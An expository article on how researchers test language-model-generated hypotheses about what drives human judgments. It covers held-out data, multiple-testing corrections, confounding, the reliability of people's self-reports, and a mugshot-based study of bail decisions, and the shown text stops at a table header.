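# Validating language-model-generated hypotheses about what drives human judgments

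## What counts as a driver of a judgment

Language models can read thousands of records of human choices and propose, in plain words, what influenced them. Given pairs of chatbot answers and which answer people preferred in each pair, a model might propose that people like answers that sound confident. Researchers call this hypothesis generation, and they have tried it on bail decisions, news headlines and survey responses, among other things. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, a lecture to economists, point out that researchers have many rigorous tools for testing a hypothesis but mostly rely on intuition to come up with one. Language models help researchers come up with hypotheses, but nearly all of their proposals sound sensible, including the false ones, so researchers still have to test them.

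A driver of a judgment is a feature whose change would change the judgment, other things being equal. If confidence drives preference, then rewriting a hesitant answer to sound sure, without changing anything else, will make people more likely to pick it. This definition is close to the philosophical view that causes are means of manipulating their effects, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2001) describes as popular among social scientists and statisticians. A correlate is a feature that occurs more often with one judgment than with another, for whatever reason. Drivers are usually correlates too, so records of past judgments are a sensible place to look for them, but many correlates are not drivers.

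A hypothesis, in what follows, is a plain-language statement that a named feature raises or lowers the chance of a judgment.

### The usual pipeline

Most methods combine a dataset of items and judgments, a model that proposes features in words, an annotator (a person or another model) that marks whether each item has the proposed feature, and a statistical test. One example is a study of child protection in Michigan by Jason Baron and colleagues, which Dell and Rambachan summarise. The items are case notes that investigators wrote about families, and the judgment is whether to open a case.

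The team first trained a model to predict from a note how likely the investigator was to open a case. They then grouped cases with similar risk according to administrative records and selected the notes with the highest and lowest predictions in each group. They used a language model to identify what distinguished the two sets of notes. It produced five themes, including corroborated injury and evidence that the child was receiving adequate care. The team then tested how well the five themes alone predicted the decision on cases they had set aside.

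The measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (here, an opened one) above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The themes achieved about 84% of the full prediction model's gain over guessing.

Many teams now find their contrasts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a text's numerical representation as a few active features out of many. In *Position*, a paper defending the method, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish a feature, which is a number in the network, from a concept, which is a quality described in words that a text may or may not have. To put a feature into words, a language model reads texts with high and low values of the feature and describes what the high ones share. One feature learned from headlines was described as "Protests or actions of dissent". An annotator then marks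 a sample of texts for the described quality, and the agreement between the marks and the feature's values measures fidelity, or how closely the description matches the feature.

Some signal is lost when a numerical feature is translated into a verbal description. Dell and Rambachan ran a sparse autoencoder on 2,951 explanations that American households had given for their inflation expectations, and kept 589 of them for testing. Ten ordinary survey variables accounted for 10.8% of the variation in expectations. Adding 20 numerical features raised this to 16.7%, but adding the verbal descriptions of those features instead raised it only to 14.7%, so about a third of the gain was lost. A hypothesis can therefore fail because it is worded inaccurately, even when the network found a real pattern.

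The test itself is usually simple. Write *y* for the judgment and *h* for the annotator's mark, 1 if the item has the feature and 0 if it does not. The quantity of interest is

$$E[y \mid h=1] - E[y \mid h=0],$$

the average judgment on items with the feature minus the average on items without it.

That difference means little if the annotator can see which answer won, because they may then start seeing confidence in the winners. Annotators should therefore work blind, without knowing the outcome, the hypothesis or anything else that could bias them. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), a study of disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another, two language models marked 300 test sentences without seeing the human judgments, and even then their marks were used only to select items for a person to recheck. Hiding such information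 is not always enough. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, compared happy moments described by women and by men, and found that the women's more often mentioned children or family. They warn that the annotators may themselves associate women's activities with family, and so may have marked the feature where it was absent.

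### Ruling out chance

A flexible method can always find some pattern in the data it has searched. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, gives the standard remedy, which is to fit the model on one part of the data and measure its errors on another part not used in the fitting. The rule has to be a bit stricter for hypotheses. Held-out data are judgments used only to test hypotheses, and never to propose, word or select them. If a researcher tries five wordings on the test data and reports the best one, those data are no longer held out.

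Dell and Rambachan call the separation a firewall, and conclude that if it holds, the test is equally fair wherever the hypothesis came from. They caution that a language model may have seen the test data during its own training, in which case the firewall had failed before the study began. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, worries more about the researchers, who have many chances to pick which features to measure and which to report, often without noticing.

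Held-out data limit the risk that a single false hypothesis will pass a test by chance, but language models propose dozens of hypotheses, and the risk that at least one false hypothesis passes grows with the number tested. Suppose a researcher tests 20 false hypotheses against a threshold that each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

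The Bonferroni correction, the crudest fix, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold drops from 5% to 0.25%, which brings the chance of even one false success (the familywise error rate) back below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. For the six tests in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which compared two ways of explaining to people why a review might be fake, the threshold was 0.05/6, or about 0.8%. With a lower threshold, real but modest effects may also fail, so Carlson prefers procedures that tolerate a small, stated number of false successes when there are thousands of tests.

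Zhong and colleagues took another milder route, with a system that compared pairs of text collections across 675 problems. One model proposed hypotheses and a second marked the texts, both using only half of the data, and 3,296 hypotheses passed this automatic check. Human annotation was expensive, so the team hand-picked 21 of these, partly for being likely to succeed, and paid crowdworkers to mark texts from the other half. They kept 13 of the 21, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false discoveries among those kept to 10%. Nobody knows how the other 3,275 would have fared. People often misread these numbers. Dell and Rambachan, for example, report 3,296 candidates of which 13 survived correction, which wrongly suggests that the correction was applied to all 3,296.

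The effects were smaller when humans checked them. The gap between Air Canada and its low-cost subsidiary in how often reviewers complained about legroom was 0.38, out of a maximum of 1, when a model annotated the reviews, and 0.16 when crowdworkers annotated fresh ones. The human figure was also smaller for each of the four other discoveries that Zhong and colleagues describe in detail.

### Confidence and length

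Chance is easier to rule out than confounding. Imagine a dataset of 400 pairs of chatbot answers, where exactly one answer in each pair sounds confident. In 300 of the pairs, the confident answer is also the longer one. Suppose that readers care about length but not confidence, so the longer answer in every pair has a 70% chance of winning.

| | Pairs | Expected wins for the confident answer |
|---|---|---|
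| Confident answer is longer | 300 | 210 (70%) |
| Confident answer is shorter | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All pairs | 400 | 240 (60%) |

The confident answer wins 60% of the time even though confidence has no effect. A language model that read these pairs would reasonably propose that people prefer confident answers, and the statistical test would support that hypothesis. If the two answers in each pair were equally likely to win, the probability of 240 or more wins out of 400 would be less than 1 in 10,000, well below the Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests.

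Suppose we collect 400 new pairs from the same source. Confident answers are still mostly the longer ones and readers still like length, so we should again expect 240 wins for the confident answers. Further samples would give about the same result. Success on held-out data shows that the association isn't a fluke of one sample, but it doesn't show why the association exists.

Length here is a confounder, a feature that influences the judgment and tends to occur together with the feature named in the hypothesis. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) give a real example from American politics in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*. Talk of national parks helps predict a speaker's party, even though the parks are not a partisan issue, because public land and the parties' voters are both spread unevenly across the states.

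Xu and colleagues propose comparing answers within groups that share the suspected confounder. In the invented data, the longer answer wins 70% of the time whether it is the confident one or the hesitant one, so confidence adds nothing once length is accounted for, and the hypothesis fails. Grouping can also uncover support for a hypothesis. If confidence helped in medical questions and hurt equally in jokes, the two effects could cancel in the pooled data, and a method that searched only for overall differences would miss both. In the extreme version, known as Simpson's paradox, a pattern in the pooled data reverses inside the groups.

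Controlling for confounders works only for those that someone has thought of and measured. Length is easy to count, but it is much harder to establish whether the confident answers were also more accurate, and there may be a third difference that nobody has named. The direct approach is to change the feature and see whether the judgment changes. A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of an item that are meant to differ only in the named feature, such as a hesitant and a confident version of the same answer at the same length. Readers in the invented example would split evenly between the two. Making such pairs takes care, because a writer who adds confidence may also add words.

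Predicting that readers will prefer the confident answer is right 60% of the time, which beats a coin toss, but only because the people or machines that write the answers usually make the confident ones longer. If the confident answer were the longer one in only 100 of the 400 pairs, readers with the same tastes would prefer it in 70 of those pairs and in 90 of the other 300. It would then win 160 of the 400 pairs, or 40%, and the same prediction would do worse than a coin toss.

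### Three claims about a choice

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers fail to distinguish three claims about what a model has achieved when its account of a choice passes a test, and that each claim needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a model predicts what people choose. Accuracy on held-out choices supports this directly, but it doesn't show why people chose as they did, because many mechanisms can produce the same choices. Someone who turns down a gamble may dislike losses, dislike risk in general, or have looked longest at the worst outcome. A separate claim is that a model produces plausible rationales. The right evidence for this is that readers or experts find the rationales coherent and informative, but their judgments don't show whether the rationales have anything to do with the source of the decision.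 The strongest claim is that a model explains the choice, meaning that its account tracks whatever actually produced or shaped it. This requires evidence that is tied to one specified influence and that a merely plausible story would fail to match. Wang sets out a standard for such evidence. Even then, the evidence supports the explanation only for the task and population studied.

Establishing the two weaker claims does not establish the strongest. A model trained on the 400 pairs would predict better than chance, and if prompted for a reason, it could generate the explanation that people take confidence as a sign of competence. Most readers would find that explanation plausible, but it would be false. Wang allows for an intermediate achievement, which is proposing a mechanism worth testing. Most of the pipeline's output is at this level, including hypotheses that have passed on held-out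 data.

Wang argues that machine explanations should not get a lower standard just because people's accounts of their own choices are also selective and often come after the fact. Psychologists do not take those human accounts at face value either, so this seems right. A strict standard also has practical value. As Liang notes, a model that identifies what causes economic development is more useful than one that only predicts which countries will escape poverty, because a government can act on the causes.

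### Reasons and causes

Plausible rationales mislead partly because the word "reason" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons that favour an action from reasons for which someone acts. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. One reason in favour of the tax is that it will reduce child obesity, but a corrupt minister might introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. She could still give the obesity argument in public, and it would be sound, even though it was not why she introduced the tax.

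Other causes are not the person's reasons. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives several true explanations of why a woman named Jess went to the hospital: her father was in intensive care, she is a dutiful daughter, and she always goes on Tuesdays. Only her father's condition was, in her eyes, a reason to go. Her Tuesday habit may explain the visit just as well, even if she never thought about it. A driver can be one of the person's reasons or another kind of cause. For example, a reader may pick the longer of two answers and say, correctly, that it was more accurate, even though they would have picked it for its length anyway.

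Two terms distinguish such cases from lying. A post-hoc rationalisation is a set of reasons composed after the outcome is known, whether or not those reasons contributed to the outcome. A confabulation is a sincere but unfounded account of causes, produced without access to them. The corrupt minister knows that her stated reasons are false, so she is not confabulating, and if she planned her speech in advance, she is not rationalising post hoc either. The reader who credits accuracy may be doing both. Language models can easily produce rationalisations too, since a model that has already seen the winner can attach familiar psychological vocabulary to it. Wang lists this possibility among the alternatives that a real explanation has to beat.

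The records can contain rationalisations before any model reads them. In the Michigan study, the investigators who wrote the case notes also made the decisions. An investigator who has already decided to open a case may describe the bruises at length and the tidy kitchen in one line. The five themes would then predict the decision very well, but they would partly describe how investigators justify it. The same doubt applies to the finding that the better investigators were 10.1 percentage points more likely to record evidence of adequate care. They may look harder for evidence against their first impression, or they may only write more of it down. Dell and Rambachan suggest testing whether training the weaker investigators to search for such evidence would improve their decisions. Such a trial would change the supposed driver itself instead of relying on what investigators wrote.

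## People's explanations of their own choices

A trial like the one Dell and Rambachan suggest for child protection is slow and expensive. It would be much easier to ask the investigators why they opened each case, and to accept a hypothesis if it matched their answers. That works only if people know what influenced them, and psychologists have debated whether they do for half a century. The evidence so far is that people are very accurate about their reasons for some choices and badly wrong about their reasons for others.

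### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence against self-reports comes from a fake consumer survey. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost one almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nisbett and Wilson discovered this by accident while trying to influence shoppers through the smell of the garments, which didn't work. They could only guess that position mattered because shoppers put off choosing until they had seen every pair.

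When the interviewers asked people why they had chosen a pair of stockings, nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson say that knit, sheerness and weave seem like good reasons for liking stockings, but the pairs did not differ in any of these. Researchers who used such reasons as an answer key would reject the true hypothesis, that people favour the item on the right, and could accept a false one about sheerness.

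People also credit influences that had no effect. In another of the experiments, 152 students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. How moving the students found the passage did not detectably differ between the two versions, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the passage's impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have much the same effect.

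Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people usually explain a choice by judging what would plausibly have caused it, using theories of behaviour shared across their culture, rather than by remembering how they made it. A guest who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may only have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody they strongly disliked had come. Many of these shared theories are true, so many such explanations will be true. Even the true explanations are confabulations, because the guest would have given the same answer if it had been false.

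These experiments can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected them to be. They admit that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Others may have been right that something else mattered more to them.

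### Comparing participants with observers

A correct report doesn't prove inside knowledge, since a stranger with the same theories might have guessed just as well. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given just a general description of the situation.

They describe an experiment in which Nisbett and Nancy Bellows applied this test. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters independently varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how much each detail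 had influenced each rating. Observers who had never seen the file guessed how such details would influence their own judgments.

The experimenters controlled the details, so they could calculate each detail's actual effect from the difference in average ratings. The table gives correlations across the details, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement.

| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
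|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers accurately reported what influenced their ratings of intelligence, where academic credentials are commonly known to count, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). For the other three ratings, the readers' reports were close to useless, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson infer that both groups drew their answers from the same source.

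The agreement between readers and observers is impressive, but the low accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. Each correlation rests on only five details, so one unusual detail can change it a lot. The actual effects are also averages over many readers. If the spilled coffee lowered one reader's opinion of the applicant and raised another's, the average effect could be zero, and both readers would be scored as wrong even though they correctly reported an influence. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

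### Reasons for choices that people never made

The stocking study has a similar limitation. Position must have influenced some shoppers, but nobody can tell which ones, so we can't be certain that any particular shopper's denial was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who gave false explanations of their choices.

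Researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. Three times in each session of 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

Participants missed most of the swaps. After excluding two people who saw through the trick because it was performed clumsily, the team had 354 swaps, of which participants noticed 46 (13%) at the time. The team then interviewed everyone, told them about the trick, and let those who now claimed to have noticed something pick out the photographs they suspected. Even with a generous count of these later identifications, the total came to no more than 26%. Participants were somewhat more likely to notice a swap when they had unlimited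 time to choose, but whether the two faces looked alike made no difference. Before revealing the trick, the interviewers also described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing, and 84% were confident that they would have spotted a swap.

People explained choices that they had not made. Some were certainly confabulating, because they cited features that only the face in the photo they were now holding had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn woman. Many reasons were too general to tell which face they referred to.

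Three blind raters compared these explanations with the ones that people gave for their real choices. The two sets did not differ in emotion, detail or certainty, and were about equally long. Confidence and detail are therefore poor evidence that a reason is true. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, in which confabulation is the norm even for choices that nobody has tampered with. Their data cannot settle this, because no one knows what drove the original choices. A person can give a true reason for an ordinary choice and still make one up when an experimenter hands them the wrong photograph.

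The result comes from quick judgments of strangers' faces, made with nothing at stake and no reason to suspect a trick. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt most participants would have caught the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them.

### When people get it right

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people give inaccurate reports when experimenters ask the wrong questions. In their model, people can report what they are attending to, or what they recently attended to and still remember. If an experimenter asks about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. A shopper who was looking at fabric, for example, had probably paid no attention to where it lay on the table. People also have to infer when asked for a general account of many past trials, which they piece together from whatever comes to mind.

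Ericsson and Simon do not take people's reports at face value, even in good conditions. If an experimenter asks people whether they solved a puzzle by breaking it into smaller goals, a "yes" is weak evidence, because anyone could say it without remembering anything. It is much stronger evidence that someone remembers the steps if they immediately name particular goals that fit the puzzle and the rest of their behaviour. Transcripts of people thinking aloud as they work are the closest thing to a direct record, and researchers have since used them as data for discovering models of choice.

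This is a good defence of verbal reports, but they still can't serve as an answer key. A driver that people never attend to, such as position, would be missing from even the most careful think-aloud transcript.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study, because introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding and not the causes of that process. A shopper may have correctly reported that the pair on the right seemed sheerer, even though its position made it seem so. If so, the shopper was not confabulating about their own thoughts. But this reply has the same limit, because a hypothesis about what drives a judgment is a claim about causes, and the shopper's report would still identify the wrong one.

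The strongest evidence for self-reports comes from choices in which people could hardly avoid attending to the relevant features. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, gave each participant 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two movies. A table described nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices.

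In the two studies of homes, the correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86. For movies, where participants later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen, it averaged 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only slightly. The 147 decision scientists who made predictions about the home studies guessed a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only three guessed one as high as 0.80.

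Morris and colleagues also used observers, and gave them a much better chance of being accurate than Nisbett and Bellows had. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for describing accurately how that person had chosen. The participants still did better, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, so the observers scored about 0.63 and 0.32. The participants therefore knew something about themselves that an observer could not get from shared theories or from watching them choose. This knowledge may have come from introspection. It may also have come from memories of similar choices or theories about their own tastes, although people with more experience of renting homes or choosing movies were no more accurate.

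One reason for the contrast with older results may be that earlier researchers fitted the wrong model. According to Morris and colleagues, studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds up the results. Only 40% of their own participants did so, and the rest took shortcuts. If a researcher fits a weighted sum to someone who took a shortcut, the estimated weights will be wrong, and an accurate report can look like a mistake. This criticism doesn't apply to the stocking study, where it was clear without fitting a model that people favoured the stockings on the right.

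The more important difference is that Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, displayed every attribute in a table, and then asked about those same attributes. They did not ask whether a home's position on the left or right influenced the choice. They suggest testing whether people can also report the influence of subtle visual cues, which would repeat the stocking study with better measurements. They also expect people to be less accurate when the attributes are less explicit, and perhaps in social choices, where people may not want to know about or admit their biases.

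Accuracy varied widely between individuals, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics the team measured reliably predicted accuracy, including how much insight people thought they had into themselves. Researchers therefore have no known way to pick out the accurate reporters in advance.

People's reports of what drives their choices may be inaccurate even when they are given a list of attributes to rank. In a thesis on food choice, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes and then rank the attributes. The top-ranked attribute matched the one implied by the person's choices for only 12.9% of people, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in estimating importance from the choices rather than from inaccurate reports, since 27 choices are not many for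 nine attributes.

### Correcting a model's summary

All of these experiments asked people to produce an explanation, or to put numbers on one. A researcher could instead show people an explanation that a model has inferred from their choices, and let them correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tried this in *From Weights to Words*, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing movies.

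The team first had a language model read pairs of options, list reasons why people might choose each one, and condense the reasons into ten dimensions. The dimensions for dilemmas included moral integrity, privacy and efficiency, and those for movies included emotional depth, action and humour. The team then linked each dimension to a direction in the numerical representation of the texts, so that every option had a score on all ten.

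Each participant made 20 choices, and one group did only that. In the two feedback groups, three statements, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", appeared under each pair after the participant chose. One of these groups could keep or remove each statement. The other could change each statement's strength on a five-step scale, which for movies ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

The preference model gives a person a weight for each dimension. Write *θ* for the ten weights and *u* for the ten differences in score between options A and B. The probability of choosing A is then

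$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta \cdot u}}.$$

To estimate the weights, the team minimised

$$-\sum_{t}\log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar{\theta}\rVert^2.$$

The first term makes the weights fit the choices, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards *θ̄*, the weights that the person's corrections imply. The number *μ* sets how much the corrections count relative to the choices, and if it is zero, the corrections have no effect.

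Wojtowicz and colleagues preregistered their study, which means they published their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. They measured three outcomes. Accuracy was how often the model correctly predicted held-out choices. Liking was which summary of their own preferences people favoured when shown two, one from a model that used their corrections and one from a model that did not. Endorsement was how accurate people considered each model's prediction for a new pair of options. Where possible, the team picked a pair on which the two models disagreed.

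For the group that only made choices, the team compared the ten named dimensions with ten random directions. The named dimensions' predictions were more accurate, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for movies, and people also endorsed them more. The team did not test liking in this group.

The feedback groups are more relevant to self-reports because both models in those groups used the same ten dimensions and differed only in whether they took account of the corrections. The table shows how much the corrections added. An asterisk marks gains that are not statistically significant.

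| Choices and type of correction | Accuracy, settings tuned afterwards (points) | Accuracy, settings used live (points) | Liking | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, change strength | +2.3 | +1.1* | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Movies, keep or remove | −0.7* | +0.1* | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Movies, change strength | +2.6 | +0.5* | +1.37 | +0.52 |

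People liked the corrected summaries and endorsed the corrected predictions in all four rows, but the corrections did not always improve accuracy. Wojtowicz and colleagues point to the movie group that could keep or remove statements, whose members clearly preferred the corrected summary even though it predicted their choices no better than the uncorrected one.

The divergence is wider than it appears in that row. The team chose the tuned settings after the experiment, using data from some participants to choose them and data from others to score them. This is a fair way to estimate what the method could achieve, but participants saw and judged only summaries and predictions from the live settings, so their judgments should be compared with the live column. In that column, the corrections significantly improved accuracy in only one of the four groups, though people approved of the results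 in all four.

People might approve anyway because the live settings relied heavily on their corrections, so the summaries partly repeated what they had just told the model about themselves. The effect on liking was also about twice as large for movies as for dilemmas, and Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that tastes in movies are easier to put into words. That would make a summary easier to recognise, whether or not it described what drove the choices.

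Still, with tuned settings the corrections improved predictions in three of the four groups. Even with the live settings, they helped when the model had seen only a few choices, though the advantage shrank as it saw more. What people said about themselves could therefore partly substitute for observing their choices.

None of this shows that the ten dimensions drive people's choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried ten unnamed directions chosen to capture as much of the variation between the texts as possible, and these predicted choices of movies about as well as the named dimensions did. The language model that wrote the named dimensions was given only the options, not any participant's choices, and it listed reasons that would sound sensible for a large and varied group of people. Such a list is very close to what Nisbett and Wilson mean by a shared theory of behaviour. If people tended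 to pick whichever movie was on the right, none of the dimensions would have captured that tendency, and participants could not have added one that did.

### What a self-report can validate

Self-reports are good evidence about features that people could see and were attending to, especially if the reports are more accurate than well-informed observers' guesses. Asking people what mattered to them is a reasonable way to check a hypothesis about size or traffic when they have chosen between homes described in a table. Self-reports can also improve predictions when there are few choices to learn from. And if people approve of a summary, they recognise themselves in it, which matters for systems that people are supposed to inspect and correct.

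A denial is much weaker evidence. Almost every shopper denied that position affected their choice, and as a group they were wrong. If a model proposes that people prefer longer answers, that hypothesis is just as worth testing when people insist they don't care about length.

Agreement between people and a language model can also mislead. A language model is trained on a great many explanations of human behaviour, so when it proposes a driver, it is in much the same position as the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, who agreed closely with the participants even where both were wrong. The same caution applies when researchers check features discovered in chatbot ratings against the reasons annotators wrote down. A match is more informative if a person or model without access to the ratings would not have guessed the feature.

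## What judges respond to in defendants' faces

Shared theories of behaviour are less of a worry if nobody would have guessed the hypothesis. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) looked for such hypotheses about which defendants judges jail before trial. They found that judges are more likely to release defendants who look well-groomed and those with heavy faces. People, rather than a language model, put these features into words, but later researchers who use language models follow much the same steps.

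### Predicting detention from a mugshot

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or reoffend. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected records of arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from January 2017 to January 2020, along with the mugshots that the sheriff's office posts online. They used 22,696 cases to train their models and 9,604 others, with a detention rate of 23.3%, for their main results. They set aside another 19,009 until a journal had accepted the article.

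One model predicted detention from age, gender, current charge and criminal record. Another, a neural network, used only the pixels of the mugshot. Together they had an AUC of 0.780, and the mugshot network alone had an AUC of 0.625. The network's gain over guessing, as a share of the combined gain, was therefore

$$\frac{0.625-0.5}{0.780-0.5} = 44.6\%.$$

This is the basis for the article's claim that the face accounts for "up to half" of the predictable variation. By another common measure, the share of variance explained, the figure is about 27% (0.03 out of 0.11). The network explains only about 3% of all the variation in the decisions, predictable or not. These figures also don't measure how much the face adds to the other records, because a mugshot usually reveals information the other model already had, such as gender.

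Even so, the network separates defendants quite well. The detention rate was 20.4 percentage points higher for the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions than for the quarter with the lowest. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

### Making pairs of faces

The network has millions of parameters, and none of them is labelled with a facial feature such as "scruffy". A common way to interpret such a network is to highlight the pixels that most affect its prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried this with a network that predicted age, but the method highlighted almost the whole face.

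They could have shown people real mugshots of detained and released defendants and asked what differed, but any two real faces differ in many irrelevant ways. Suppose there are 200 irrelevant features, and each has a 50% chance of seeming to explain the difference in any one pair. After five pairs, about six features will, on average, fit every pair (200 × 0.5⁵). If the faces in each pair are so alike that an irrelevant feature has only a 10% chance of fitting, the expected number that fit all five pairs drops to 0.002 (200 × 0.1⁵).

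Ludwig and Mullainathan made pairs that similar with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates faces and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The two are trained against each other until the generated faces look realistic. They trained theirs on 33,100 mugshots, according to their 2023 working paper of the same title.

The next step is morphing. Write *x*₀ for a randomly generated face, *m*(*x*) for the predicted chance of detention for a face *x*, and *p*(*x*) > 0 for the condition that *x* is a realistic mugshot. The working paper defines the two faces in a pair as

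$$x^- = \arg\min_x \{\lVert x-x_0\rVert : m(x)\le 0.10,\; p(x)>0\},$$

$$x^+ = \arg\min_x \{\lVert x-x_0\rVert : m(x)\ge 0.35,\; p(x)>0\}.$$

These are the realistic faces closest to the starting face that have a low and a high predicted chance of detention. The program finds them by changing the starting face in small steps, each in the direction that changes the prediction fastest. In one published pair, the predicted chance of detention is 13% for one face and 41% for the other.

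### Putting the difference into words

Ludwig and Mullainathan paid people online to name the differences between the morphed faces, rather than doing it themselves. They compare the faces to Rorschach ink blots, onto which imaginative researchers could project their own ideas. They took agreement among these people as a sign that a difference was really in the pictures.

The first check of the method used faces morphed by predicted age. People who weren't told what the difference was learned to pick the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

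Fifty-four people each looked at 50 pairs of faces, guessed which face in each pair had the higher risk of detention, and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy started close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. At the end they described the differences they had seen, and three research assistants sorted the descriptions into categories. Nearly 40% of participants mentioned grooming.

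The 67% measures how well people learned to predict the network's output, not the judges' decisions. When other participants guessed which of two real defendants a judge had detained, they were right 51.4% of the time.

To find another feature, the team trained a new network on detained and released defendants matched on grooming and skin tone, so that neither could help it predict detention. They morphed faces with this network and showed them to 52 new people. About 22% described the higher-risk faces as thinner or the lower-risk faces as wider, rounder or heavier. This agreement was modest for an open-ended question, but enough to suggest a feature worth measuring.

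### Scoring real mugshots

Nobody had yet connected these words to a real defendant, so the team asked 343 other people to rate real mugshots for grooming on a nine-point scale. A separate group of the same size later rated them for heaviness. Two people's grooming ratings of the same face had a correlation of only 0.14, but each face in the main results had about 11 ratings, and averaging them removes much of the noise.

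The table shows how the average ratings relate to the network's predictions and to the actual decisions.

| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the network's predictions explained | 2.5% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Variation in the decisions explained | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Change in detention rate per standard deviation (points) | −2.0 | −2.8 | |
| Gap in detention rate between bottom and top quarters (points) | 5.5 | 7.0 | |

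The gaps between quarters are larger than the gap between violent and non-violent arrests, so the patterns are not trivial. But the two features capture only a small part of what the network uses. Gender alone explains 19.5% of the variation in its predictions. Adding age, race, skin tone, four psychological ratings and laypeople's guesses raises this to 22.3%, and adding the two new features raises it to 27.3%. Most of the remaining variation is still unexplained, although some of it is probably prediction error.

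The two features look better when measured by how much of the network's ability to predict judges they reproduce. Together they have an AUC of 0.553, which captures 42% of the network's gain over guessing, and they reproduce 18% of the variance it explains. Both figures are well below the 84% that the five themes achieved in the Michigan study of child protection, but that study used investigators' notes, which, unlike faces, are already in words.

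After the journal accepted the article, Ludwig and Mullainathan repeated the main analyses on the 19,009 untouched cases and found similar results. These cases included 4,759 arrests from the last six months of the data, so the patterns held for new people and a later period. This is a much stronger check than testing on the 9,604 cases alone, because the team had run many models on those while writing the article.

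### Who was blind to what

The procedure also separates people from information that could bias them.

| Who | What they worked with | What they did not have |
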